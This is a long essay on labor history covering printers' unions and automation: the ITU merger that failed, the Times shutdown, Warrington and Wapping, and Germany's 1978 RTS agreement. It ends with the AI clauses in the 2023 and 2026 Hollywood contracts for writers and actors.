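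The jobs that replaced typesetting went mostly to members of the Newspaper Guild or to people outside any union. The ITU had one chance to follow that work, a merger with the Guild that the two unions proposed in 1976. It would have put reporters working at terminals and printers in the composing room under one contract. According to Hochwald, the unions planned to merge in 1978, then postponed it to 1980 and again to 1981, when the ITU's executive board voted against it. Hochwald attributes the refusal to the printers' long history of controlling their own work and their view of it as a skilled man's trade, which made them uncomfortable joining a union of mostly white-collar workers.

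Parker suggests that a single union covering all the newspaper crafts might have resisted automation much less, because some of its members would have gained from it. The Guild's demand for a veto in 1965 gives reason to doubt this, although the Guild represented only office staff. A merged union would at least have kept some strike leverage as the work moved from the composing room to the newsroom. Instead, Freeman writes, computerized production let managers publish a paper while most of their workers were on strike, and two decades later the Daily News and the New York Post used that ability against the remaining unions.

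## Fleet Street and Wapping, 1978-1987

The New York Times stopped using hot metal in July 1978. London's national newspapers, known collectively as Fleet Street, were still phasing it out in 1986. Their unions had at least as much control over production as Big Six had, and kept it longer. Then one publisher equipped a plant in secret and replaced its production staff over a weekend.

### Who ran production

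Compositors and other craft workers belonged to the National Graphical Association (NGA). By the 1980s, most of the less skilled and clerical staff, along with some skilled printers, belonged to the Society of Graphical and Allied Trades (SOGAT). Blissett's *Fatally Divided*, a University of Hertfordshire article based mainly on interviews with union officials, describes the unions' control over hiring and staffing. Every national paper had a closed shop. At News International, Rupert Murdoch's British newspaper company, the union chose a single candidate for each vacancy. The unions also decided how many people worked a shift and who could do which task.

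The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that The Times lost a week's publication in 1984 because it had hired a librarian without consulting the union, although the librarian was already a member. That May, printers at The Sun refused to handle a front page mocking the miners' leader Arthur Scargill, and the paper came out with a blank space where his picture should have been. The trade was also closed to women, and in 1977 all of the more than 5,000 compositors at the national papers were men.

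Most bargaining took place in the chapels. Times Newspapers, which published The Times and The Sunday Times, dealt with 65 of them, according to *Turmoil behind The Times* (Cockerell, 1978). Bill Keys, SOGAT's leader, complained to Cockerell that owners signed national agreements and then made private deals with the shop floor. Marmaduke Hussey, the company's chief executive, said most owners had been family firms that could not afford a strike. His two papers lost 13 million copies to unofficial disputes in 1978, according to *Presses of ‘The Times’ have fallen silent*, a news report from that December.

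In the mid-1970s, publishers and national union leaders drew up a Programme for Action, which offered voluntary retirement, severance pay, better pensions and retraining as Fleet Street adopted new technology. Union members voted it down. A planner who had spent two years designing one paper's new system wrote in *Why Wapping* (London Review of Books) that management scrapped the project after the ballot. Brenda Dean, who succeeded Keys, later blamed the London chapel leaders. She told a seminar recorded in History & Policy's *Going to the Press* (2011) that they feared losing local power and thought they could carry on as before, because any stoppage meant the publisher lost a whole issue.

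### The Times shuts down for a year

In 1978 Hussey tried to force the change. His company could afford a long fight because its owner, the Thomson Organisation, was making large profits from North Sea oil. He offered better pay and no compulsory redundancies if staff accepted smaller crews, an end to unofficial stoppages, and computers. He said he would suspend publication if the chapels had not agreed by November 30. Cockerell reported that national union leaders had apparently suggested the date, since they also wanted to take power back from the chapels.

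The hardest issue was direct input, in which journalists and the clerks who took classified advertisements typed their text straight into the computer. Joe Wade, the NGA's leader, accepted computers as long as only NGA members operated them. The ITU had made the same claim to the Linotype in 1889, but direct input made a second operator unnecessary, so Wade's condition would have removed much of the saving. Management said the investment would pay off only if half the NGA's composing-room jobs were cut.

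Publication stopped on November 30, and the NGA would not talk until the company withdrew its proposals on technology. *Trade Union collective identity, mobilisation and leadership* (Costley, 2021) notes that rival papers printed extra copies to fill the gap and hired many of the locked-out workers. This weakened the lockout, which depended on the workers running out of money before the company did. By July 1979 the company had agreed to resume printing without first reaching a deal on direct input, according to NZPA-Reuter's *‘Times’ parley resumes after Thomson steps in*.

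The papers returned in November 1979 after 347 days. The Spectator (1979) judged that management had got "almost nowhere" on new technology. Management had won a phased staffing cut of 16 to 18 percent, against the 20 percent it wanted, but had agreed to large wage increases and to payoffs that averaged nearly £20,000. The shutdown cost Thomson more than £30 million. Management had expected the computer system to save £2 million a year, so even if it had won full use of the system, the savings would have taken at least 15 years to cover that cost.

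In 1980 the journalists, whom Thomson had paid throughout the shutdown, went on strike over pay. Thomson sold both papers to Murdoch the following February for about $22 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Labor mediator called in at London Sunday Times* (1981). Journalists at The Times did not type directly into the system until 1986. The NGA therefore delayed direct input by about seven years at a company that had already bought the equipment. This is as direct a case of a union slowing automation as the New York Post giving up its computer in 1965.

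### Warrington and the new labor laws

Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government, formed in 1979, changed the law on strikes in stages. An act of 1980 confined lawful picketing to the strikers' own workplace, and an official code of practice suggested no more than six pickets at an entrance. The 1980 act also restricted secondary action, in which workers put pressure on an employer by disrupting other firms that deal with it. An act of 1982 made unions themselves liable for unlawful strikes, with damages of up to £250,000, and narrowed lawful disputes to those between workers and their own employer. It also let an employer dismiss everyone on strike without facing unfair dismissal claims. From 1984 a union also needed a ballot before it called a strike.

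The damages were less dangerous to a union than disobeying a judge. An employer could ask a court for an injunction ordering the union to stop. If the union carried on, it was in contempt of court, and the judge could fine it and then order sequestration, under which court-appointed accountants took control of its money and property.

Eddy Shah, who published free weekly papers around Manchester, was the first employer to use these laws in a major dispute. He wanted to end the NGA's closed shop. Before the conflict, he bought a second-hand press, installed it in Warrington and trained unemployed people to run it in about three weeks. Other recruits set the type on computers. On July 4, 1983, six NGA members at his Stockport office went on strike. He dismissed them eight days later, and the papers kept appearing.

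The NGA asked advertisers and other printers to boycott Shah, and then called a mass picket at Warrington, which was unlawful because the strikers worked in Stockport. In November a judge fined the union £50,000, then £100,000 more, and ordered its assets sequestrated. The NGA kept operating with cash, and one branch emptied its account and carried about £70,000 out of the bank in plastic bags. Around 4,000 people came to Warrington on the night of November 29, but police with batons drove them off, and Shah's vans left at five in the morning.

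The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, had promised in 1982 to coordinate support for any union that faced legal action under the new laws. In December 1983 its General Council voted 31 to 20 against backing the NGA's unlawful action. The NGA apologized to the court the next month. Fines and damages came to more than £1 million.

Costley, a former NGA official, argues that new technology and non-union labor beat the union, and that the law mattered less. Shah told him the same. This seems right for Warrington, where the papers came out from the start of the strike and the boycott had little effect even before the courts intervened. But Shah had made himself nearly self-sufficient. A national daily needed railways and wholesalers to reach its readers by breakfast, so a ban on secondary action would protect it much more than it protected Shah.

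### The move to Wapping

Murdoch bought a site at Wapping, two miles east of Fleet Street, in 1978 and started building there in 1980, according to The Battleground's *The Death of Fleet Street* (2026). The plant cost £100 million. In 1985 News International told the unions that it would print a new evening paper there, the London Post, and perhaps some of its existing titles. It was in fact preparing to produce all four its national papers at Wapping: The Times, The Sunday Times, The Sun and the News of the World.

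To run the plant without the print unions, the company turned to the electricians' union, the EETPU. The union's Southampton branch recruited the workers, while its representatives assured the print unions that EETPU members at Wapping were only installing and testing equipment. The EETPU had a grievance because a print union had earlier poached members of its London press branch. Dean acknowledged at the seminar that the poaching was indefensible.

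National papers usually went out by train, and the rail unions had promised to support the printers. News International instead hired TNT, an Australian transport company, to take its papers by road to the wholesalers' depots.

The company planned the dismissals too. Its lawyers advised that if it needed to get rid of the workforce, "the cheapest way would be to dismiss employees while participating in a strike". Strikers had no legal right to redundancy pay. Murdoch wanted at least 4,000 redundancies, which would have cost about £80 million at the average payoff in the 1979 settlement, nearly as much as the plant.

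After meeting the unions in late September 1985, News International demanded a ban on strikes, an end to the closed shop, legally binding agreements, and sole control over staffing and technology. All the unions refused, but in December the EETPU changed its mind. In January 1986 the company gave the other unions six months' notice that it would end its agreements with them. Their members voted overwhelmingly to strike and walked out on January 24. The company dismissed them the next day, and that night TNT's trucks carried out about 4.5 million copies of the company's two Sunday papers. Murdoch had trained replacements in advance, as the Washington Post had done before its pressmen struck in 1975.

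The company dismissed about 5,500 people, according to Blissett and the TUC's *The Wapping Dispute*. *The Battleground* puts the number at about 6,000. The strike ballots fit the lower figure better. In them, 4,546 members of SOGAT and the NGA voted, which leaves almost a thousand of the 5,500 to account for the engineers who also struck and the people who did not vote.

Murdoch still needed journalists. He offered them an extra £2,000 and free health insurance if they moved to Wapping, and threatened to dismiss them if they refused. Tony Dubbins, who led the NGA at the time, estimates in *Wapping was never about technology* that only about 20 of 300 turned him down, and he calls the rest scabs. Some of those who moved had grievances against the printers. A year earlier, printers had kept producing The Sun during a strike by its journalists, and the print unions had excluded the journalists'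 union from the talks about technology.

### Fifty-four weeks of picketing

The strikers could no longer stop production, so they tried to stop distribution. Pickets gathered outside the plant day and night, and in the first weeks they delayed the trucks enough to hurt sales. Murdoch spoke to the home secretary and to Thatcher, who assured him that the police would get his papers out on time. The police then closed nearby roads and at times stopped residents from leaving or entering their homes. On May 3, mounted officers charged a demonstration of more than 12,000 people, and over 250 demonstrators were hurt. Police made 1,262 arrests during the dispute, and one teenager died. Hackney Museum's *The Wapping Dispute (1986-1987)* counts 410 injuries among officers.

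SOGAT also told its members at the newspaper wholesalers not to handle Murdoch's titles. The boycott could have been decisive, because SOGAT had closed shops at the three largest wholesalers. It worked in London, Liverpool and Glasgow but failed in much of the country. It was also unlawful secondary action, and on February 10 a judge fined SOGAT £25,000 and ordered the sequestration of its assets, which Costley puts at £17 million. SOGAT's executive called off the boycott in May to get its money back, which infuriated the London branches.

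The members' votes show how support changed. All the figures come from Blissett.

| When | Who voted | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1985 | Machine-room chapel | Immediate 24-hour strike | 306 | 520 |
| January 1986 | SOGAT at News International | Official strike | 3,534 | 52 |
| January 1986 | NGA at News International | Official strike | 843 | 117 |
| Around June 1986 | SOGAT strikers | Accept the company's offer | 1,415 | 2,081 |
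| Around June 1986 | NGA strikers | Accept the company's offer | 165 | 648 |
| Later in 1986 | SOGAT strikers | Accept a slightly better offer | 960 | 2,372 |
| Last months of the dispute | All SOGAT members | Pay 58p a week to fund the dispute | 44,265 | 51,187 |

The first offer included redundancy pay, a review of union recognition after a year, and the Times's old building and printing equipment as a gift. The second added the right for unions to represent individual members at Wapping. Neither offer restored the jobs, although the company said it would stop barring strikers from applying to Wapping.

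The last vote settled the matter when SOGAT's members refused to contribute 58p a week. If the union still had about 200,000 members, this would have raised roughly £3 million in six months, about as much as the national union had already spent. It was a far smaller sacrifice than ITU members across the United States had accepted in 1963, when they agreed to give 3 percent of their earnings to New York's strikers and others.

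News International then began new contempt proceedings over the picketing. On February 5, 1987, SOGAT's executive voted 23 to 9 to end the strike without consulting the strikers, and the NGA followed the next day. The company honored its last offer and dropped its legal actions. The strikers got their redundancy pay, but the unions lost recognition.

### Why the unions lost

Tony Burke, an NGA executive member during the dispute, argues in *The truth behind Murdoch’s war on the print unions at Wapping* that technology was never the real issue. He points out that unions had already accepted new systems at provincial papers and were holding talks with other national publishers. He says News International kept them talking while it prepared to sack everyone. Dubbins agrees, and thinks no union could have beaten Murdoch, the courts, the police, the electricians and the journalists together.

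There is strong evidence that the company deceived the unions. It negotiated over a newspaper that never appeared while it secretly discussed an alternative workforce with the EETPU, and by January 1986 its terms included almost nothing the unions could accept. But technology also mattered, since the company could not have replaced its compositors so easily without direct input. And in 1985 the unions were defending a position they had held for a decade. They had turned down a comprehensive agreement in the 1970s, and the NGA had kept direct input out of The Times after a year's shutdown.

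The planner in the London Review of Books attributed the dispute to that refusal, although the union leaders who faced the consequences were "far more adaptable" than their predecessors. The refusal helps to explain why Murdoch wanted to be free of the unions and why he stood to save so much by cutting all the jobs at once, but not why he would not recognize them when they offered more flexibility in the autumn of 1985. He could insist on all his demands because he was nearly ready to print without the unions.

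The unions might still have stopped Murdoch a few months earlier. In June 1985 a small SOGAT branch of maintenance workers called a meeting to show evidence that Wapping was being equipped for all of his titles, but none of the production chapels' officers came. In early September somebody smuggled out a dummy copy of The Sun printed at Wapping, proving that the presses were running. Most of the chapels did nothing, and the machine-room chapel voted against a 24-hour strike.

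Murdoch was unusually vulnerable then because he was trying to raise much of the $1.55 billion he needed to buy six American television stations, and lenders knew that his London papers supplied most of his profits. News International managers told Blissett that a strike at that point would have won concessions, including continued union recognition and jobs at Wapping for some of the printers. They also said a nationwide boycott by the wholesalers in 1986 would have forced a settlement within days.

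Blissett blames the missed chances mainly on personal hostility. The London chapel leaders had opposed Dean's election and distrusted her. She could not legally encourage an unofficial strike, and relations were so bad that nobody could find out privately whether she wanted one. Dean and Dubbins also disliked each other, and during the strike she held secret talks with Murdoch without telling the NGA.

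These quarrels clearly did damage, but Blissett probably gives them too much weight. Most of the people he interviewed were union officials who had fought each other for years and were likely to remember the dispute in personal terms. The wholesale workers had simpler reasons to ignore the boycott. It was unlawful, and joining it meant risking their jobs for much better-paid printers in London. Some members in the machine room also voted against striking because they feared that the company could already publish without them. It could not yet do so in September, but it could by January.

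Even Blissett thinks that after a strike in 1985, News International would still have replaced the old composing rooms with the same technology and cut many jobs. But he expects it would have negotiated the cuts, as Murdoch's company did in Australia, where the union kept its recognition and won generous voluntary severance. On this account, their divisions lost the British printers good terms but made little difference to the pace of change after 1985.

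### What happened to the jobs, the papers and the unions

The TUC says that 670 printers at Wapping replaced 6,800 people in Fleet Street. Khan and Salinsky (2026), who wrote a play about the dispute, put the new workforce at about a fifth of the old one. The figures probably cover different groups of staff, but by either count at least four in five jobs disappeared.

The savings were large compared with the cost of the plant. If News International replaced 5,500 people with 1,000, and each of the 4,500 lost jobs had cost £15,000 a year (a guess), it would have saved about £67 million a year and recovered the £100 million it spent on Wapping in about 18 months. A negotiated move would eventually have produced most of the same saving, so breaking the unions gained Murdoch speed, smaller payoffs and freedom to manage as he chose afterwards. Burke says the profits helped pay for the company's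 move into satellite television.

Most national publishers withdrew recognition from both print unions soon after the strike and shed thousands of staff, according to Blissett. Robert Maxwell had already secured large job cuts at the Mirror by threatening and cajoling its unions. By 1990, according to Khan and Salinsky, every national paper that had used hot metal in Fleet Street had moved to computerized production.

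Supporters of the change had promised more newspapers, and a few appeared. Shah launched the national daily Today in March 1986 but sold it within four months, and it closed in 1995. The Independent started later in 1986 and hired some of the journalists who disliked Wapping. The greatest growth had come earlier and outside London, where the number of free local papers roughly doubled between 1979 and 1983. Cheap typesetting made it easier to start a paper but did not bring in readers. Dubbins cites the later collapse of the national and provincial press as proof that the promise was false, though the internet probably did far more of that damage than Wapping.

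The unions never recovered their position. In 1991 the provincial publishers ended their national agreement, and the NGA and SOGAT merged. The EETPU had supplied Murdoch's workforce but never got a recognition agreement at Wapping. News International later set up its own staff association, and Burke says that a law passed under Tony Blair's Labour government still helps the company exclude outside unions.

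## Germany's national agreement on computer typesetting, 1978

In 1978, as The Times headed for a year-long shutdown over the same issue, West Germany's printing industry settled how to introduce computer typesetting in a single national agreement. Reaching it took about three years of talks and three weeks of strikes and lockouts. Publishers could install computer typesetting as they liked, but for eight years they had to give part of the new work to compositors.

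### Why the publishers had to sign

German compositors had benefited from earlier typesetting machines. In 1900 they won a national rule requiring employers to staff the machines with trained hand compositors, as Uhl (2015) explains in *Maschinenstürmer gegen die Automatisierung?*, a history of the printing union's response to automation. By the 1970s their union was IG Druck und Papier, which organized the whole printing industry and had a section for journalists.

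The union's first attempt to prepare for photographic typesetting failed. In the late 1960s, expecting a recession, it gave up 3 percent in a pay round in return for an agreement on labor-saving machinery. A boom followed, and the agreement was never used, while employers invested record sums, mostly to save labor. In *Rationalisierung und Humanisierung* (1980), the union official Erwin Ferlemann estimated that about 40,000 jobs, most of them skilled, were lost in ten years.

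Computers raised a further problem because typesetting could now leave the printing industry. Publishers had always sent manuscripts to a printing firm, but now their own typists could key the text on a screen and send the firm a tape or disk. Newspapers could have their editors do the same. If the union had bargained only with printing firms, the work would have moved to publishers, where the rules did not apply. The ITU had faced the same problem with mats and news-agency tape, and responded by having its members set the material again.

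German union leaders on a study trip to the United States learned that clothing firms had at times agreed to use only goods with a label showing they were made on union terms. They considered a similar agreement for printing, in which firms would accept only text keyed on union terms. Hensche, a former member of the union's board, writes in *Arbeitskämpfe in der Druckindustrie* (2019), his memoir of these disputes, that the idea became unnecessary in 1977, when the newspaper and magazine publishers' associations joined the talks.

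Three employers' associations negotiated with four employee organizations. The publishers offered retraining, severance pay and help with moving, but refused to let a union contract decide how they organized work. The union wanted a claim on the new jobs themselves. Its chairman, Leonhard Mahlein, said it had understood from the start that about half the typesetting jobs would disappear.

### Strikes at eight plants and a national lockout

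IG Druck und Papier had been through a similar conflict in 1976, in a strike over pay. Brodmann (1982), in *Arbeitskampf und Pressefreiheit*, counts about 16,000 workers at the 48 plants where the strike began. The employers locked out workers across the country within hours. In a strike at selected plants, a union pays support only to the members it calls out, but a national lockout forces it to support members everywhere. The dispute cost the union 33 million marks, about three-quarters of its assets.

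In 1978 the strikes were smaller. After many short warning strikes, the union called out the staff of four newspaper plants on February 28, and later added two more newspaper plants and two magazine plants. The employers again responded with lockouts. The lockout at Munich's newspapers was open-ended. The national lockouts came in three waves. The first lasted 24 hours, the second lasted 48 hours, and the third, which began on March 14, was open-ended. The lockouts drained the union's funds and kept many rival papers from taking the struck papers' readers, the way London papers took readers from The Times when it closed that winter. Hensche gives no total for the number locked out in an industry that employed about 230,000 people.

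Talks resumed on March 16 under Josef Stingl, head of the federal employment agency, and the two sides settled on March 20. In 1980 the Federal Labor Court tightened the rules on lockouts, and by its calculation the printing employers' lockout had been unlawful. By then the union had already borne the cost of the lockout and needed help from the German trade union federation, the DGB, to recover.

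### What the agreement reserved

The RTS agreement takes its usual name from the "computer-controlled text systems" (*rechnergesteuerte Textsysteme*) in its full title. Its text appears in *Metalltarifrunde in Nordwürttemberg/Nordbaden 1978* (1978), a set of documents on that spring's settlements in metalworking and printing. The agreement covered printing firms and newspaper and magazine publishers throughout West Germany, and divided the work at the new screens as follows.

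| Work | Who had a claim to it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Designing non-standard advertisements, making up pages, correcting text on screen | Skilled printing workers, especially compositors | Eight years after a firm converted that task |
| Keying text | First, the firm's own skilled and office workers whose jobs the system had removed, unless other staff already did the keying | As long as the agreement lasted |
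| Editing | Editors, whose employer could not make them key other people's text | As long as the agreement lasted |

A firm could give the reserved tasks to others if it could not find suitable skilled workers, or if the rule would have put existing staff out of work. Only editors who had typed their own first drafts before the computers came had to key their own stories. The agreement therefore allowed some direct input, which the NGA was keeping out of The Times altogether.

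Publishers that converted later could face the eight-year rule for less time. A publisher that moved page make-up to computers in mid-1979 had to keep skilled workers on it until mid-1987. But the rule ran only to the end of 1988, so a publisher that converted in 1985 would have faced it for less than four years unless the two sides extended it. This gave publishers a small reason to wait, though they gave up the savings while they waited.

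Work at the screens counted as office work, which could pay less than a compositor's wage. Compositors who moved to this work received the difference as a supplement, which rose with each pay increase. For most other workers, the supplement shrank by a fifth of its value at each pay round from the second to the sixth, and then ended. Metalworkers who also struck that spring won full protection against downgrading for only 18 months. After that, raises could gradually absorb their supplement.

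Workers learned the new equipment on full pay, normally for up to a month. Those who lost their jobs could get up to 13 weeks' paid retraining if the firm had other jobs to fill. A compositor who took a job in another town received one and a half times the moving costs and, for a year, any difference in pay. Dismissed workers were entitled to severance pay, so the agreement, unlike the New York contract of 1974, allowed layoffs. The German publishers promised certain tasks to a trade, rather than jobs to particular people as New York's publishers had. Firms could still hire young compositors for those tasks, but the new hires would be protected for only a few years.

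The rules on screen work covered everyone who used the machines. Employers had to pay for an eye examination before a worker started and normally every year after that. People who looked mainly at a screen for more than four hours at a stretch got five minutes away from it every hour or 15 minutes every two hours. Where that was impractical, screen work was limited to six hours a day. The agreement set basic standards for contrast, flicker and glare, and barred employers from using the keyboards to measure individual performance unless a local agreement allowed it. Ferlemann compared the threat to jobs to a locomotive that pulled the health rules along. He thought other industries, which had far more screens, could copy the rules. He blamed his union for not explaining this to the other unions sooner.

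### One set of rules for competing publishers

In New York, Dorothy Schiff could leave the publishers' association in 1963, make her own deal and have the city's readers to herself for nearly four weeks. In London, Murdoch's move to Wapping promised him much lower costs than his rivals'. German publishers had less to gain from acting alone, because the RTS agreement bound their competitors to the same rules. A publisher who gave the new work to compositors did not have to fear that a rival was saving money by using typists.

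The agreement also depended less on the union's strength in each firm, because the employers' associations signed for their member firms, including those where the union was weak. In 1976 about 45 percent of printing workers belonged to the union, whereas New York and Fleet Street had closed shops.

Employers could avoid an industry agreement by leaving their association, and some eventually did. In 1989 the union struck for ten days and won a ban on regular Saturday work, with exceptions for some newspapers and magazines. The night before the settlement, a large magazine printing plant owned by Gruner + Jahr left the association so that it could keep working Saturdays. Two other plants soon did the same, and the union could not bring them back under the rule. At Burda, another publisher, the union won a court case over the agreement and only then discovered that the printing company had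 never joined the association. Hensche saw these cases as the first signs of a much wider retreat from industry agreements.

Germany also gave workers a different kind of say inside each firm. All employees of a workplace, whether or not they belong to a union, elect a works council. By law, the employer must inform and consult the council about new equipment and ways of working, and since 2021 this duty has expressly included artificial intelligence. When a major change will harm employees, the council can also press for a "social plan" that compensates them. It cannot call a strike, but its rights do not depend on the power to stop production. A London chapel could stop a paper overnight but had few legal rights over management's plans, so it lost its influence once Murdoch could print without it.

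German law gives works councils weaker rights in press companies, but the RTS agreement still required publishers to follow the rules on consulting them about new workplaces. Councils could also negotiate better terms locally, and they wanted different things. At Gruner + Jahr in Hamburg, an early user of the new systems, council members thought the compositor's trade was ending. At the union's 1977 congress, they criticized its draft and proposed that staff rotate through all the jobs so that everyone kept some skilled work. The congress rejected the criticism, but a 1980 company agreement adopted most of their plan. The works council at a Stuttgart plant that had automated typesetting and printing by 1976 sided with the union and expected the old skills to remain useful.

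The German case only partly supports Parker's suggestion that a union covering all the newspaper crafts would resist automation less. IG Druck und Papier fought its hardest dispute up to then over compositors' jobs. Hensche explains that compositors and the related trades were the core of its active members and held a key position in production. But the union accepted the machines, which Big Six had resisted for years, and settled for a temporary claim on the work.

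### What became of the compositors

The agreement probably did little to slow the spread of computers. It did not limit what publishers could install, and it allowed some editors to key their own stories. According to LabourNet (2021), a German labor-movement website, the union had wanted to slow the change as well as soften its effects. Uhl judges that the eight-year rule could at most slow the displacement of compositors, and notes that the union failed to win a permanent staffing rule like that of 1900.

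German newspapers converted gradually, but conversion had already started slowly before the agreement. Employers had doubts too. In the late 1950s, some members of Berlin's employers' association tried to expel a firm owner for promoting offset printing, which later worked well with cold type. The automated Stuttgart plant also broke down often. Separating the agreement's effect from these causes would require a comparison with firms outside it.

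The largest fall in employment came before the agreement. The printing industry had 280,000 workers in 1970, 230,000 in 1976 and still 225,000 in 1985. Although the total changed little after 1976, compositors lost jobs while the number of unskilled workers and women grew. Hensche says that more than 50,000 people once worked in the affected departments and that most of those jobs disappeared over the years.

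He also says that the agreement largely prevented layoffs. He helped lead the union, so his judgment is not neutral, and there are few figures to check it. Unemployment among compositors was not especially high in the late 1980s, which is consistent with his claim, but the growth of other printing work may also explain it. It is unclear how many compositors moved to the screens, retrained or took severance. In *…unseren Beruf gibt es nicht mehr…* ("our occupation no longer exists"), Heßler introduces interviews with former compositors and press workers. One heading quotes a man who found it "completely fine that the times are changing", but a few interviews cannot show how typical he was.

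The eight-year limit may have been more adequate than it looks. If 7.5 percent of a composing room's staff left each year, as at the Washington Post, about 46 percent would have gone after eight years, close to the half of the jobs that Mahlein expected to lose. Postponing the loss could therefore have saved many people from dismissal, provided that firms kept their compositors and hired few new ones. But firms kept training compositors, and by the late 1980s more than half of the trainees were women. Barnett's warning about slow change applies here, since newcomers can bear the loss that older workers avoid. These newcomers at least learned the computer systems, and their trade became part of a new occupation, the media designer.

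Employers mocked the agreement as paying a stoker to ride on an electric locomotive. The comparison was unfair to the rules reserving page make-up and correction, because somebody still had to do that work. The complaint that the rules kept typists and journalists out of it is stronger. Typists who already keyed text could continue, but a publisher generally could not give them the reserved tasks until the eight-year reservation period ended. The rules mainly protected journalists from extra work, and their largest association had joined the printing union in rejecting an earlier draft that a white-collar union accepted.

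Computer typesetting weakened the union's strike leverage, because a publisher could send finished pages to a plant elsewhere. This took years to show, because few firms converted fully at once. In 1984 the union struck for nearly 12 weeks and helped win a 38.5-hour working week, which spread the remaining work a little. Its later strikes relied more on pressroom workers. In 1994, during a recession, it made ambitious demands but ended up with the old contract unchanged.

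## Writers, actors and journalists: contract rules on AI since 2023

The German agreement of 1978 could reserve work for compositors because somebody still had to assemble pages and correct text. Since 2023, American screenwriters, actors and journalists have faced software that can produce a rough version of the finished work. Most of their new contract terms concern what an employer may do with that version and whom it must pay.

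The Hollywood unions had to strike before they got contract rules on AI. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) stopped work for 148 days in 2023, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days. The strikes overlapped for nearly eleven weeks. Both unions bargained with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the studios jointly.

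### The writers' terms of 2023

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the writers had demanded that AI not write or rewrite "literary material", the contract's term for the stories and scripts that earn writers pay and credit. They also wanted to ban using AI as source material and training it on their work. The new Article 72 (WGA, 2023) only partly met the first two demands and left the third unresolved.

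Under Article 72, a studio can still generate a script with AI, but the output is not literary material, because AI is not a person and therefore not a "writer". A writer who reworks somebody else's screenplay normally earns the rewrite minimum, which is lower than the screenplay minimum. If the draft came from AI, the studio has to disclose this and pay the writer as if the draft did not exist, which means the full screenplay minimum plus an extra fee for starting without assigned material. The AI draft also can't reduce the writer's credit or the rights that the originator of a story keeps.

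Suppose, with invented figures, that the minimum is $100,000 for a screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without Article 72, a studio would save $60,000 by giving the writer an AI draft to fix. Article 72 removes that saving and adds the extra fee. This is a little like the printing unions' bogus rule, except that the studio uses what the writer produces. Article 72 matters less to writers who can negotiate far more than the minimum.

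Article 72 does not require studios to hire a writer. It makes AI drafts more expensive if they need a human to fix them, but it would do little to protect writers if studios could film AI scripts unchanged. Studios also have a copyright reason to keep writers involved, and they reserved the right to reject any use of AI that might weaken their copyright.

Another clause bars a company from requiring a writer to use AI that generates script text, although it can require other tools, such as a plagiarism detector. Writers need the company's consent to use AI. Anything they then write with it counts as literary material and earns full pay. This rule is the closest the writers came to the ITU's 1889 claim on the Linotype keyboard, because the writer who operates the machine keeps the work.

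Both sides simply reserved their legal rights on training. The companies also agreed to meet the union at least twice a year, if asked, to discuss how they use AI. The meetings are confidential, and most script development happens in private, so it's hard for outsiders to tell whether Article 72 has changed what studios do.

### Paying actors for their digital copies

According to the Authors Guild, the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and then use the scans for any purpose, including AI training. The 2023 contract instead required consent and payment for a "digital replica", a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness.

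DLA Piper explains that when a replica is made with the performer's participation during a job, the producer owes at least what the performer would otherwise have earned. If a film needs one more scene after shooting has ended, and the actor's fee would be $1,000, the producer pays the $1,000 but avoids bringing back the crew and rebuilding the set. Such replicas are therefore still worth using when they save something other than the actor's wage. Producers could negotiate the price freely for replicas made outside the job, such as one the performer already owned.

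A producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't consent to a digital replica, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members. The union argued that producers had already been making scans a condition of employment, though less openly. An actor who accepts the scan keeps some control, because the producer must describe each later use in reasonably specific terms and get consent for it, with a few exceptions. But a background actor with little bargaining power may find it hard to refuse the initial scan.

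The contract also covered "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that look like real people but do not copy any particular person. A producer who wanted to use one had to notify the union and bargain with it. This could cause delay, but the union had no right to refuse, and the contract set no price.

### The 2026 contracts

Neither the writers' nor the actors' union struck in 2026. The writers reached a deal after roughly three weeks of talks, which Fortune (2026) called a surprise, and signed it four weeks before their old contract expired. The actors settled on May 2, about two months before their contract expired, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Both new contracts run for four years instead of the usual three.

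The table lists the main AI terms. The changes come from the WGA (2026) agreement and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Issue | 2023 | 2026 | Main effect on the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft given to a writer | Full screenplay pay and credit | Unchanged | Removes most of the saving |
| Making writers use AI to write | Forbidden | Unchanged | Bans compulsion, not AI |
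| Training AI on scripts | Legal rights reserved | Notice of some outside licenses, and a meeting if asked | Notice only |
| Replica made for a job | Consent, and pay as for the work itself | Now includes replicas made without a scan | Price and consent |
| Replica made elsewhere | Consent, pay negotiable | At least a day's minimum pay, plus residuals (payments for reuse) | Price and consent |
| Replica used for dubbing into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 | Ban without consent |
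| Replica used during a strike | No specific ban | Forbidden where consent is required and the performer could refuse to work | Ban |
| Synthetic performer | Notice and bargaining | Must also bring "significant additional value" | Delay and a risk of damages |

The writers' one new AI clause is narrow. A company must notify the union if it is paid to license scripts to an unaffiliated firm that will train a publicly available AI system on them. The union can then ask to meet about the license, including "remuneration, if any". The company does not have to share the money, and the notice requirement does not cover a studio that trains a system for its own use. In 2023 the union had demanded a ban on training.

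The writers instead used their bargaining strength to get more money for their health fund. The fund was short partly because an "industry contraction", as the WGA called it in its summary, had reduced the number of jobs. The deal should bring the fund at least $321 million in additional contributions. In WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, the union says it accepted the four-year term to get those increases.

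A staffing clause outside the AI article may do more for jobs. Since 2023, some television series have had to employ at least two writers during filming, besides the writer in charge. From 2027 the rule will also cover many pay-television and expensive streaming series whose scriptwriting overlaps slightly with filming. The rule resembles those of the composing room, and it protects the jobs whether or not the studio uses AI. Unlike Article 72, it doesn't depend on anyone proving where a script came from.

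### Why the studios refused a price on synthetic actors

By the time the actors negotiated, producers were promoting an AI-generated actress called Tilly Norwood. The union was expected to propose a so-called "Tilly Tax", which would require anyone using a synthetic performer to pay into a fund what a union member would have earned. Two studio sources told the entertainment news site TheWrap that the proposal was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* adds that studios have always been reluctant to write rules for technology with no record of use, and that this reluctance helped cause the 2023 strike.

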